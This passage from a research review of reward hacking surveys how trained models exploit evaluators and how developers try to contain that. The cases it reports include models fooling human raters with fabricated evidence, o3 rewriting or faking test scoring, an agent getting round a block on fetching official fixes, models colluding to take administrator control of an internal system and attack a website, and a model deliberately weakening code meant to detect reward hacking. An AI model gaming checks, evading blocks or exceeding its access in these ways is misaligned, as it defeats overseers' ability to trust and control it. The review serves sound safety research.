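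*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) recounts a more innocent case at OpenAI from the same year. The company built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality it wanted to offer. That reward model scored answers that mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures slightly higher than comparable answers that didn't. The trained models mentioned creatures more, the company used some of their outputs to fine-tune new models, and several versions of ChatGPT ended up mentioning goblins excessively. Any language model will mention a goblin now and then, so the exploit required no clever discovery, though the exact rate in the base policy is unknown.

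### People as evaluators

Human evaluators also have flaws. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether ordinary training with human feedback teaches a model to exploit those flaws. The paper distinguishes this from experiments such as Denison and colleagues', in which researchers design the reward to lead a model towards known kinds of misbehaviour.

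The researchers used two tasks. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. They trained one version against a reward model built from general user preferences, and another against a reward model built from human judgements of such arguments. The second task was competitive programming. In a pilot, the human evaluators had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The full test suites had 34 tests on average.

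After training, people judged outputs from the old and new models without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten minutes for a program, and earned more money for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Human approval | Human error rate | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | up 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
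| Reading, task-specific judgements | up 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | up 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in which questions it failed don't affect the comparison. On those questions, the trained models got their wrong answers accepted much more often.

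Before any reinforcement learning, people already accepted more than 40% of the base policy's wrong answers to reading questions, so training only had to favour the more persuasive of these. The trained models picked out evidence that suited their answers or made it up, and gave consistent arguments with subtle errors of cause and effect. In programming, they wrote code that was harder to read, had fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, and passed the tests that evaluators thought of.

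During this training, reward models and two easy tests scored the policies' outputs, and no person did. The exploits the policies learned also worked on people because the reward models and tests shared people's weaknesses. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators had strict time limits. Evaluators with several hours would presumably have caught more of the errors, but developers who need many thousands of ratings usually can't pay for that much time.

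### Exploits that coding models found unaided

Test suites, rather than people, grade models trained on code, and a few experiments show how often these models find an exploit without help. *Countdown-Code* gives the clearest count. Its task is to combine some numbers into an expression that equals a target, and the model can edit both the file that states the problem and the file that checks the answer. Of eight models that went through reinforcement learning with no preparation, two learned to cheat and the other six got better at the arithmetic.

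One of the two cheating models, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, changed the target to match an expression it could already work out. This is similar to an honest attempt that arrives at the wrong number, which may be why the model found it. It is unclear whether the two cheating models started out with higher rates of cheating than the six honest ones.

In one of the environments behind *SimHack*, a program earned full reward by passing either a hidden set of tests or the few examples shown in the prompt. Among the early programs that passed only the examples, ordinary wrong solutions were much more common than blatant hard-coding. Both earned the same reward, but hard-coding came to dominate because it works on almost any problem. The simulator also ranked problems by how strongly cheating on one would spread to others. The top-ranked problem had produced a program that stored the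 answers for three grid sizes and returned zero for everything else.

Developers have described similar discoveries in full-scale training. The Qwen team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained to fix real software issues from GitHub, a code-hosting site. A project's history can contain the official fix, and earlier agents had read it with a simple command. The team therefore deleted the branches, tags and links to the original repository before training.

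Late in the run, the policy found other ways to get the same information. It tried to reconnect its local copy to GitHub, download the project again, or fetch the history with general-purpose download tools. The team couldn't cut off network access, because agents also need it for legitimate work such as installing packages and reading documentation. Instead, the team blocked any command that combined a repository address with a download tool, and manual inspection then found effectively no cheating.

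The report links the new exploits to the model's growing ability. This is plausible, since with the block in place the average attempt grew from 50 to 130 turns during training, which gave the agent more chances to come across the project's history. But ability isn't the only explanation, because a long run also draws more samples, and the later exploits appeared after the team had closed the easiest route. The team had also filtered out tasks the model found too easy, which tends to favour exploits. The individual commands are standard tools that any coding model has seen many times in its training text, but it is unknown how often the base policy combined them to fetch an answer.

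*Maco-RL* (2026) describes similar exploits in another system's early training runs. Models looked up the official fix in the project history, or copied a finished version of the missing code from a folder of build files. In an evaluation, a model recovered the code from a parallel source directory and then fixed the resulting import errors. Programmers routinely copy files, and nothing suggests that these models needed long training to start doing so, but how often they did it before training is also unknown.

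The most serious case occurred at OpenAI in 2026. By Rogero's account, models in training spent more than two months exploiting an internal software management system. They first used it to pass messages to each other and later gained administrator control. The company noticed only when the system crashed in early July. OpenAI then revoked their access, fixed the flaws and continued training. Days later the models had found a new way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterwards they reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests.

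The models seem to have progressed in small steps, first passing messages and later gaining administrator rights. Rogero concludes that training reinforced cooperation in the search for exploits. But the account doesn't distinguish what the models learned in training from what they could already do with tools, time and one another's messages, and it is unknown how often they behaved this way before training.

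### Supplying the knowledge first

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) is the largest study of how a model behaves after it learns to exploit coding tests. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic made sure the model would learn to cheat, rather than waiting for it to find the exploits itself.

The researchers taught a pretrained model about the exploits either by continuing its training on ordinary text mixed with synthetic documents that described ways to cheat on coding tasks, or by putting hints in the prompt. One of the exploits was the exit-code exploit described earlier. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training, selecting ones that were vulnerable to such exploits.

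The model learned to use the exploits, as expected. At the same point in training, its results on a range of other safety tests got sharply worse, although the coding environments did not reward the behaviours those tests measured. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When asked to write code to detect reward hacking, it deliberately weakened the code in 12% of attempts. Safety training on chat-style prompts restored good behaviour in chats but not in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. Changing the training prompt to present the exploits as acceptable largely stopped the bad behaviour from spreading beyond the exploits themselves.

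Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 programming problems with tests they had made incorrect, so the model could pass only by cheating, and they hinted at the exploits in the prompt. In runs where the model learned to cheat, the hacking rate reached about 100% within 24 steps, and misalignment scores rose at the same time. In other runs, the model never learned the exploits despite the hints, and its misalignment scores didn't rise.

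The researchers also trained a version of the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that discussed reward hacking and presented it as a way for developers to find flaws. This version learned to cheat faster, with nearly every run cheating after 10 to 15 steps. It also ended up more misaligned than the model that had only seen hints, even though it described reward hacking as harmless. The documents contained both facts about the exploits and approval of them. Jose and Stastny expect that both made cheating easier, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

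In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, an earlier reproduction by the UK AI Security Institute, models consistently learned to cheat but showed the wider misbehaviour only in some cases. Supplying knowledge of an exploit therefore seems to lead reliably to its use, but less reliably to all the misbehaviour that Anthropic saw afterwards.

The need for documents and hints probably means that exploits are hard to discover in small experiments. Jose and Stastny's training took 24 steps of four problems each. With 64 rollouts per problem, that would be about 6,100 samples, and an exploit with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per sample would have a 46% chance of appearing at least once. A researcher with so few samples has good reason to describe the exploit to the model in advance. In a run of 20 million samples, the same exploit would turn up without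 any hints.

So the Anthropic experiment is good evidence about what happens after a model discovers an exploit, but weak evidence about how likely that discovery is. The researchers also chose its environments because the tricks worked there. Comparing runs on the same environments with and without the documents would show how much the documents mattered.

*Countdown-Code* makes such a comparison on a small scale, and there knowledge of the exploit entered the training data by accident. To prepare models for reinforcement learning, the researchers collected worked solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and kept the ones that passed the tests. When o4-mini couldn't solve a problem, it sometimes rewrote the check, and those attempts passed too. They made up about 1.2% of the 15,599 solutions, or fewer than 200 examples.

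Models that had shown no sign of cheating in the first experiment still almost never cheated after this fine-tuning. Once reinforcement learning started, most of the larger ones learned to exploit the tests within 100 steps. Two of them, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, reached peak exploit rates of 80–90% during training. A Llama model of similar size stayed near zero, and some smaller models never exceeded 20%.

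In another test, the researchers kept the number of fine-tuning examples at 2,000 and varied only the share that cheated. Cheating took longer to emerge with 5% than with 10% or 20%. The final rate of cheating was about the same at every share for one of three small models, but stayed lower at 5% for the other two.

The examples had made the exploit reachable but not frequent, so sampling these models just before reinforcement learning would have given false reassurance.

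Models that can find exploits do not always use them. After EleutherAI fine-tuned two models on examples of cheating, both could find about 35% of 13 new exploit types when the prompt told them to look. Without that instruction, the GPT-OSS model still used exploits in about a quarter of cases, while the Qwen model did so in fewer than 5%. EleutherAI suspects that this lower tendency to exploit is why Qwen also learned to cheat slowly under reinforcement learning. Documents that only explain an exploit might therefore lead to less cheating than documents that show models using it.

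*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* found that models visibly cheated in its environment only once they showed, under direct questioning, measurable knowledge of what the evaluator would accept. Models from three families, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, ended training with similar levels of this knowledge and cheated 45–50% of the time. Instruction-tuned versions showed more of this knowledge than versions that were only pretrained, but their safety training partly kept them from acting on it.

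### Frontier models

Outsiders mostly see the most capable models after training has finished. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports that OpenAI's o3 and other models cheated on programming and AI research tasks. The models received no reward for their scores in these tests, and METR treats the cheating as evidence of habits they acquired in training.

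Some exploits were elaborate. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program to run on a graphics processor. Its program searched the running test's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring code had already calculated, and returned that. It also disabled the mechanism that made the timer wait for the processor to finish, so the program appeared to take almost no time. In another task, o3 replaced the evaluator with a version that always reported success.

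An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on METR's general software tasks. On a set of AI research tasks, it cheated in roughly 30% of runs, and on one of those tasks METR saw it cheat in every run. The research tasks let the model read the whole scoring function, which makes a flaw easier to find and may also prompt the model to look for one. They were also harder, and o3 ran in different supporting software, so METR couldn't tell which difference explained the higher rate. METR also thinks its methods missed some cases of cheating.

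Changing the instructions made little difference. On one task, o3 planned to cheat in 16 of 20 runs with the normal prompt. It planned to cheat in 19 runs when the prompt asked for methods the designer had intended, 16 when it said not to cheat, and 14 when it said not to reward hack. With 20 runs per prompt, those differences could easily be noise. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating plans matched the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. Human testers had a financial incentive to score well, yet METR knew of only one who had used this kind of exploit.

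How often o3's base policy cheated is unknown, but one of METR's tasks offers an indirect clue. In many runs, the agent assumed that the answers to a set of contest problems were stored nearby and wrote code to read them, although no answers were there. METR counted this as reward hacking because a model might pick up such a habit by finding stored answers during training. A model could also have learned the idea from reading about programming contests, so the source of the habit is uncertain.

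The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports a comparison that is closer to a before-and-after measurement. On a benchmark for cheating with tools, DeepSeek-V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a related model trained with much more reinforcement learning, used them in 13.9%. This is consistent with training having made pre-existing exploits more than 20 times as common. But V3 is not R1-Zero's exact starting point, and the survey calls the evidence suggestive.

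Reinforcement learning runs often start from a model that an earlier run trained. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b often exploited the graders of one set of simple tasks before the researchers had trained it at all. OpenAI had trained the model with reinforcement learning before releasing it. For a developer who builds on such a model, an exploit can be common from the first step even if it was rare at first in someone else's run.

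### Do more capable models cheat more?

Pan and colleagues' results suggest that they should, and there are recent examples. According to Rogero, in 2026 METR saw Claude Opus 4.6 try to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one group of tasks. The software company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at real software issues. The reviewing model judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known fix instead of working it out. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup.

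Systematic comparisons disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally did, except among the GPT models. On a benchmark of impossible coding tasks, more capable models also generally cheated more, except among the Claude models. On another benchmark, built on long programming projects, more capable models cheated less. The survey that compared the two DeepSeek models draws no conclusion about a general effect of scale, because the models in such comparisons differ in training, prompts and tasks as well as size.

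Part of the disagreement may come from two opposing effects. A more capable model is better at finding and using exploits, but it also solves more tasks honestly, and an exploit gains little where honest work already passes. On a fixed set of tasks, the second effect could outweigh the first. One of the benchmarks in Rogero's survey fits this explanation, since some models that didn't cheat on its standard tasks cheated on harder versions. Developers usually replace tasks their models have mastered with harder ones, so a model in training can keep meeting problems it can't yet solve honestly.

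## Can a model come to exploit an evaluator without exploring?

A model can come to exploit an evaluator even when training doesn't depend on what the model happens to try. In the cases so far, a model produced an output, the evaluator scored it too highly, and training or selection favoured it. Training can instead use only outputs that someone collected earlier, or follow the evaluator's gradient rather than rely on the model to sample a high-scoring output.

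### Copying the evaluator's mistakes

Developers often build a fine-tuning dataset by sampling solutions from a model and keeping the ones that an evaluator accepts, including any it accepts wrongly. In the median task, 20% of outputs were honest solutions and 0.01% were exploits. Removing the failures would leave about 1 exploit in every 2,000 examples. On a problem that the model never solves honestly, every accepted example is an exploit.

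Supervised training pushes the model to match these proportions, not exceed them. Its average loss, −log π(y | x), is smallest when the model gives each output the probability it has in the data. A model that fitted the median dataset perfectly would therefore produce the exploit about once in 2,000 attempts. The evaluator's score determines what goes into the dataset but has no influence after that.

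The cheating solutions in *Countdown-Code* got into its training data through a filter of this kind, and the models' cheating rates were still near zero after fine-tuning on them. But the examples may have influenced which exploit a model used later. The model that had seen them overrode the checking function, while the model that had not seen them changed the target number. The two models also differed in size, which may have affected which exploit each used.

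Supervised training in which every example is an exploit teaches a model to exploit without having to discover how. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic programs that changed unit tests, skipped them or hard-coded their answers. They then tested whether the model would cheat on coding tasks that gave it an incentive to do so, and whether it would sabotage oversight. They concluded that learning to hack causes some misaligned behaviour.

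### Cheating learned from correct answers

A model may learn to exploit an evaluator even after every exploit is removed from its training data. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini simple coding problems with visible tests, one of which expected a wrong value. When a system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special code for the faulty one, it wrote such code 28% of the time.

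The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem to find honest ones, then used a language-model judge and manual checks to remove any remaining exploits. This left 146 examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the prompt that had encouraged cheating. On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model cheated more often than the original. When they kept the prompt during fine-tuning, cheating became less common.

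The likely cause is the reasoning that the model wrote before each answer. There, the model mentioned test cases in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. The filter removed solutions with special code for a test, but fine-tuning trained the model to reproduce the reasoning as well as the code. The model may therefore have learned to think about passing tests even without being prompted to.

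Another possibility is that a model's outputs carry hidden traits that only a copy of the same model picks up. To check this, Azarbal and colleagues trained other models on the same examples. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates, cheated less. But every model cheated more than it did when trained with the prompt kept in, so hidden traits can't be the whole explanation. Training on the code without the reasoning would be a more direct test, but the researchers had not yet run it.

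Azarbal and colleagues also reported that training on the honest examples without the prompt caused nearly as much cheating as training only on exploits. A reader objected that the comparison was misleading, because the models trained on exploits had seen the prompt during training and could have learned to cheat only when told to. Azarbal and colleagues observed the effect only in this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think it is almost certainly not why frontier models cheat today.

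### Offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of earlier actions and the rewards they earned. This is useful when trial and error would be slow, costly or dangerous. The agent takes no actions during training, but it can still learn to prefer actions that don't appear in the record.

Many offline methods learn a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and then continuing with the best-looking actions. Each entry in the record contains a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. For each entry, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) towards the target

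r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum taken over all actions a′

The discount γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The record contains s, a, r and s′, but the maximum also covers actions that nobody took in s′. The network's estimates for those actions are guesses that no data can correct. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup call the resulting mistake extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018).

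For example, suppose a walking robot has three possible actions in state s′:

| Action in s′ | In the record? | True value | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short step | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| Stand still | Yes | 6 | 6 |
| Long leap | No | 0 | 14 |

The algorithm picks the leap because 14 is the highest estimate. If the step leading to s′ earned a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, the correct target for that step is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The algorithm instead uses 1 + 0.9 × 14 = 13.6, so the error spreads to an action that is in the record. One step further back, with the same reward, the target is 13.24 instead of 10. When someone switches the robot on, it leaps and falls over.

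This can happen even if the guesses aren't too high on average. Suppose ten untried actions are each worth 5, and the network's guesses have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the ten guesses will be about 8.1 on average. This is the same winner's curse that affects best-of-n selection. The errors can also grow, because the network shares parameters across states and actions. Raising the estimate for one step may raise the guess for the leap, which raises the next target.

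Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using the standard algorithm DDPG. One dataset held a million steps with a lot of random variation, and another held a million steps from a trained expert. In a third experiment, two agents learned at the same time with the same algorithm and the same data, but only one chose the actions that produced it.

In all three experiments, the agent that never acted did much worse than the one that had collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or kept growing. When trained on the expert's data, it soon preferred actions the expert had not taken and failed to learn the task.

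The experiment with two agents is the most informative, because the main difference between them was that only one acted. Fujimoto and colleagues explain that when an acting agent overrates an untried action, it tends to try it. The disappointing result goes into the data and lowers the estimate, so exploration protects the agent from its own overestimates.

This protection depends on the environment's reward being right, because exploration can correct a model's estimate of the reward but not the evaluator that assigns it. If a bug in the simulator really did give a reward of 14 for a leap, trying it would confirm the estimate, and the acting agent would keep leaping.

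Fujimoto and colleagues also proved a condition for eliminating extrapolation error. In an environment without randomness, the record gives a policy's exact value under every possible reward function only if the policy keeps to state-action pairs in the record. Their method, BCQ, approximates this by considering only actions similar to recorded ones. It matched or beat the policy that collected the data in every task they tried. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that existing algorithms did worse on Atari games than the policy that collected the data, and that a version of BCQ outperformed those algorithms.

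### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on fixed pairs of responses, with the better response in each pair labeled. The usual alternative is to fit a reward model to the pairs, then have the policy generate new responses for the reward model to score. DPO skips both steps by using a formula for the policy that reinforcement learning would ideally reach. If training maximizes a reward r minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy π_ref, the best policy gives each response y to a prompt x a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

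Solving this for r gives β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), plus a term that is the same for every response to a prompt. The policy can therefore serve as its own reward model. With y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss is

−log σ(β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)])

The function σ turns the difference between the two rewards into a probability. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference.

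*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found overoptimization even though the policy generates nothing during this training. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 then judged how often the models' summaries were better than those in the dataset.

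As the models moved further from the reference policy, this win rate rose and then fell, like the gold score in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. When β allowed a large shift, the win rate peaked about a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and then declined. The smallest model showed overoptimization almost immediately, while the largest showed little or none with IPO. GPT-4's judgements are a stand-in for people's, so the win rate might peak at a different point if people were the judges.

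A developer could easily miss the decline, because for DPO and SLiC, a model's accuracy at telling preferred responses from rejected ones had little or no relation to its win rate.

Part of the problem is bias in the labels, such as a preference for longer responses. In these experiments, the smallest model's implicit reward depended on length much more than the larger models' did. But the rise and fall remained when Rafailov and colleagues corrected for length.

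Another cause is that the loss depends only on how the preferred response's probability changes relative to the rejected one's. It doesn't require the preferred response to become more likely. In this invented example, the data contain one pair, and a third response appears in no pair at all:

| Response | Before training | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 50% | 79.52% | 5% |
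| Rejected | 30% | 0.48% | 0.03% |
| Not in the data | 20% | 20% | 94.97% |

In both outcomes, the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected response's grows a hundredfold, so the loss is the same. Outcome B is disastrous if the third response, which nobody judged, is bad.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, infinitely many policies reach the lowest possible loss while assigning some probability to responses that aren't in the training data. Contradictory labels are one way to meet these conditions. The researchers also trained a small network to choose paths through a tree, using a single preference between two paths. All three training methods they tested moved substantial probability to paths outside that pair, though DPO's results varied considerably between runs.

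They connect this to offline reinforcement learning. A language model's logits can be read as the values of possible next tokens, and the equation linking those values includes tokens that never appear in the data. If the model overestimates the value of such a token, the error can spread to the values of earlier tokens, as it did with the leap.

Training can even shift probability to a response with the opposite meaning. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to prefer "No" to "Never" as the answer to a single prompt. Across ten such runs, each on a different prompt, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

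A language model chooses the next token by comparing its internal state with a vector for each token. This training pushes the state in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction cancels much of what the two words share, such as their negative meaning, so the remaining direction can favour words that are unrelated to "No" or opposite to it.

The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Leaving out pairs whose two responses had very similar internal representations prevented the drop.

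These failures count as evaluator exploits only if the evaluator is the policy's implicit reward. "Yes" scores well under that reward simply because its probability has risen. The people who labelled the pairs never rated "Yes", so the exploit results from a missing label rather than a wrong one.

### Gradients through the evaluator

Policy-gradient training needs an exploit to turn up in a sample because it uses only the evaluator's scores. When the evaluator is a neural network that judges images, developers can also use its gradient. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, did this with Stable Diffusion, which creates an image by removing noise in a series of steps. Their method, DRaFT, treats the finished image x₀ as a function of the model's parameters θ and applies the chain rule:

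∇_θ r(x₀) = (∂x₀/∂θ)ᵀ ∇_{x₀} r(x₀)

The last factor gives the direction in which each colour value in the image should change to raise the score, even when no sampled image has contained that change.

An image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values. Suppose a small change δ to any one value changes the score by gδ. Moving every value by δ in the direction that helps raises the score by 786,432gδ. Moving each value up or down by δ at random typically changes the score by only about √786,432 gδ, or 887gδ. The directed change is therefore about 887 times as effective, and random sampling would practically never produce it.

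Attackers use such gradients to make image classifiers give wrong answers after pixel changes too small for people to notice. DRaFT can't make every such change, because it adjusts the generator's parameters rather than the pixels directly. It still generates new images at each step, so it doesn't train on a fixed dataset.

Clark and colleagues used DRaFT to train an image generator, with scores from a model that rates the beauty of images as the reward. DRaFT raised the scores more than 200 times as fast as reinforcement learning did. With 45 animal names as prompts, the images improved at first, but later the generator produced nearly the same high-scoring image every time. Randomly switching off as much as 95% of the units in the rating model did not prevent this. Adding a reward for differences between images made them more varied, but lowered their beauty scores and could make them look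 overly stylized.

They also used the method to find a classifier's flaws on purpose. They asked for a picture of a mouse but rewarded the generator when a standard image classifier labelled the result a cat. The generator kept the shape of a mouse and gave it cat-like textures. The classifier relied too heavily on texture, and following the classifier's gradient was enough for the generator to exploit this.

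Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, argue that reward hacking in such systems is a form of adversarial attack. They measured the reward's sharpness, meaning how far an image's score could fall after a small change to the image. They trained a generator with DRaFT on one preference model and recorded the ratings of two others during training. As sharpness rose, those ratings tended to fall, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. This fits the idea that the generator was moving towards images whose high scores depended on fragile details. But sharpness and the ratings could both have drifted as training went on, so the correlations don't establish that one caused the other.

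It is less clear that methods that use the reward's gradient cause more hacking than reinforcement learning does. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions an earlier hypothesis that they do because they have direct access to that gradient. But in its experiments, image generators trained with reinforcement learning also learned to produce unrealistic, high-scoring images under a wide range of rewards. A method that raises the score 200 times as fast may simply reach the same flaws sooner.

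### What exploration adds

In most of these cases, training relied on an evaluator's judgements of outputs without anyone having checked that it judged such outputs accurately. The value network overrated actions missing from the record, DPO's implicit reward rose for responses that no one had compared, and a filter accepted exploits on problems that the model couldn't solve. Reinforcement learning against a frozen reward model has the same weakness, because the policy keeps producing new outputs but the reward is still based on the same human judgements. The experiment by Azarbal and colleagues fits this pattern less well, because the judgements of the final answers were correct but the filter didn't screen the reasoning.

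Çağatan and Zhao similarly see reward hacking as a result of optimizing a proxy with a capable model, not of particular training choices. That may be too strong, because the training method clearly mattered in *Countdown-Code*, where fine-tuned models rarely cheated until reinforcement learning began. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exploration, because reinforcement learning both generated new samples and repeatedly rewarded the ones that passed.

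Exploration matters most when the evaluator is a test suite or another program without a useful gradient and the existing data contain no exploits. The model then has to produce an exploit itself. Exploration also changes which exploits the model keeps. An agent trained offline may choose an action that earns no reward because its network overestimated the action's value. An agent that tries its actions during training will usually drop such mistakes and keep the exploits that the evaluator rewards.

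The randomness used for exploration can itself become an exploit. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes work on image generators in which too much randomness during sampling left noise in the pictures. Reward models could score this noise higher, as if it were fine texture. The survey also describes GDRO, a method that trains only on images generated in advance so that new samples can't amplify reward hacking. The results for DPO suggest that a model trained this way could still overoptimize if training moved it far from the images in its dataset.

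## Which measures keep exploration from ending in exploits?

Developers rarely want to stop a policy from exploring, because it would then miss rare legitimate solutions as well as exploits. Instead, they try to limit the effects of any exploits it finds. They can keep the policy close to the base policy, fix the evaluator as training exposes its flaws, discount scores that look unreliable, or change which behaviour the reward reinforces.

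### Limits on how far the policy moves

The most common limit is a penalty on the KL divergence from the base policy π₀. For a single prompt, training then maximizes

E[R(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β is the price of each nat. DPO relies on the formula for the best policy under this objective. To derive it, let π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β)/Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives R(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. With this in place of R, the objective becomes

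β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π\*. The best policy therefore multiplies each output's base probability by exp(R/β) and rescales.

Suppose an exploit has a base probability of 1 in 10,000 and earns a reward of 1, while every other output earns 0. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.2, the best policy produces the exploit 1.5% of the time. At β = 0.1 it does so 69% of the time, and at β = 0.05 more than 99.99% of the time. The exploit becomes more likely than not once β falls below 1/ln(9,999), or about 0.109. A policy that always produces the exploit has a KL divergence of about 9.2 nats from the base policy, so below roughly that value of β, the reward exceeds the KL penalty. For an exploit 10,000 times rarer, the threshold only halves, to 0.054.

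A developer can't simply set β high, because the penalty would hold back an honest solution that starts at a probability of 1 in 10,000 as much as an equally rare exploit. In the median task, the honest solution and the exploit earn the same reward, so both probabilities grow by the same factor and their ratio stays at 2,000 to 1 for any β. An entropy bonus in place of the penalty would make them equally common.

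The KL penalty can fail completely if the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than exponentially. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyze this case in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treating the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. Suppose an output scoring s has probability 1/s³. An output that scores 1,000 then has a probability of one in a billion. Raising that to one in 1,000 adds 1 to the average proxy reward but only 0.013 nats to the KL divergence. Raising the probability of a score of 1 million to one in a million also adds 1 to the average, but only 0.00003 nats to the divergence. If the probability fell as e^(−s) instead, each of these changes would add about 1 nat.

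Kwa and colleagues prove that when the errors in a proxy reward are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the base policy, but no more true reward than the base policy earns. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit.

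They also scored 16,000 generated responses with an open reward model and found a roughly normal distribution, which is light-tailed. They then ran an adversarial search for high-scoring text, but using its best result in 1% of responses would have required more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. But Gao and colleagues had seen true reward fall in experiments with similar reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the outputs a proxy overrates most also tend to be bad. A pass-or-fail test suite can't give extreme scores, but in the example above a reward gap of 1 was enough.

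*Correlated Proxies* recommends a penalty that rises much faster for rare outputs. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 over the new policy's outputs. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the base policy. With both gains measured in standard deviations under that policy, the paper proves that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

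In the median task, r is about 0.9997. The bound separates two policies that look equally good to the test suite:

| New policy | Proxy gain | KL divergence | χ² | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always an honest solution | 2.00 | 1.6 | 4 | 1.95 | 2.00 |
| Always the exploit | 2.00 | 9.2 | 9,999 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The exploit policy's KL divergence is about six times the honest policy's, while its χ² divergence is 2,500 times the honest policy's. However, the developer has to know r. A developer who checked the base outputs by hand and found no errors would estimate r as 1 and conclude that no penalty was needed.

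The same paper also changes what the penalty compares. The usual penalty compares the two policies' choices in each state, while this one compares how often they visit each state and take each action there. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time makes choices close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose level drifts far outside the healthy range. The researchers tested both penalties on three of the simulations that Pan and colleagues had used. These are the true rewards, where higher is better:

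| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Blood glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on choices | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| χ² penalty on visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse, but only the second clearly improved on the base policy in all three. The two comparisons are the same for a chatbot that answers once, so the difference matters mainly for agents that act over many steps. Each figure comes from the penalty strength that worked best, which a developer would have to guess without access to the true reward.

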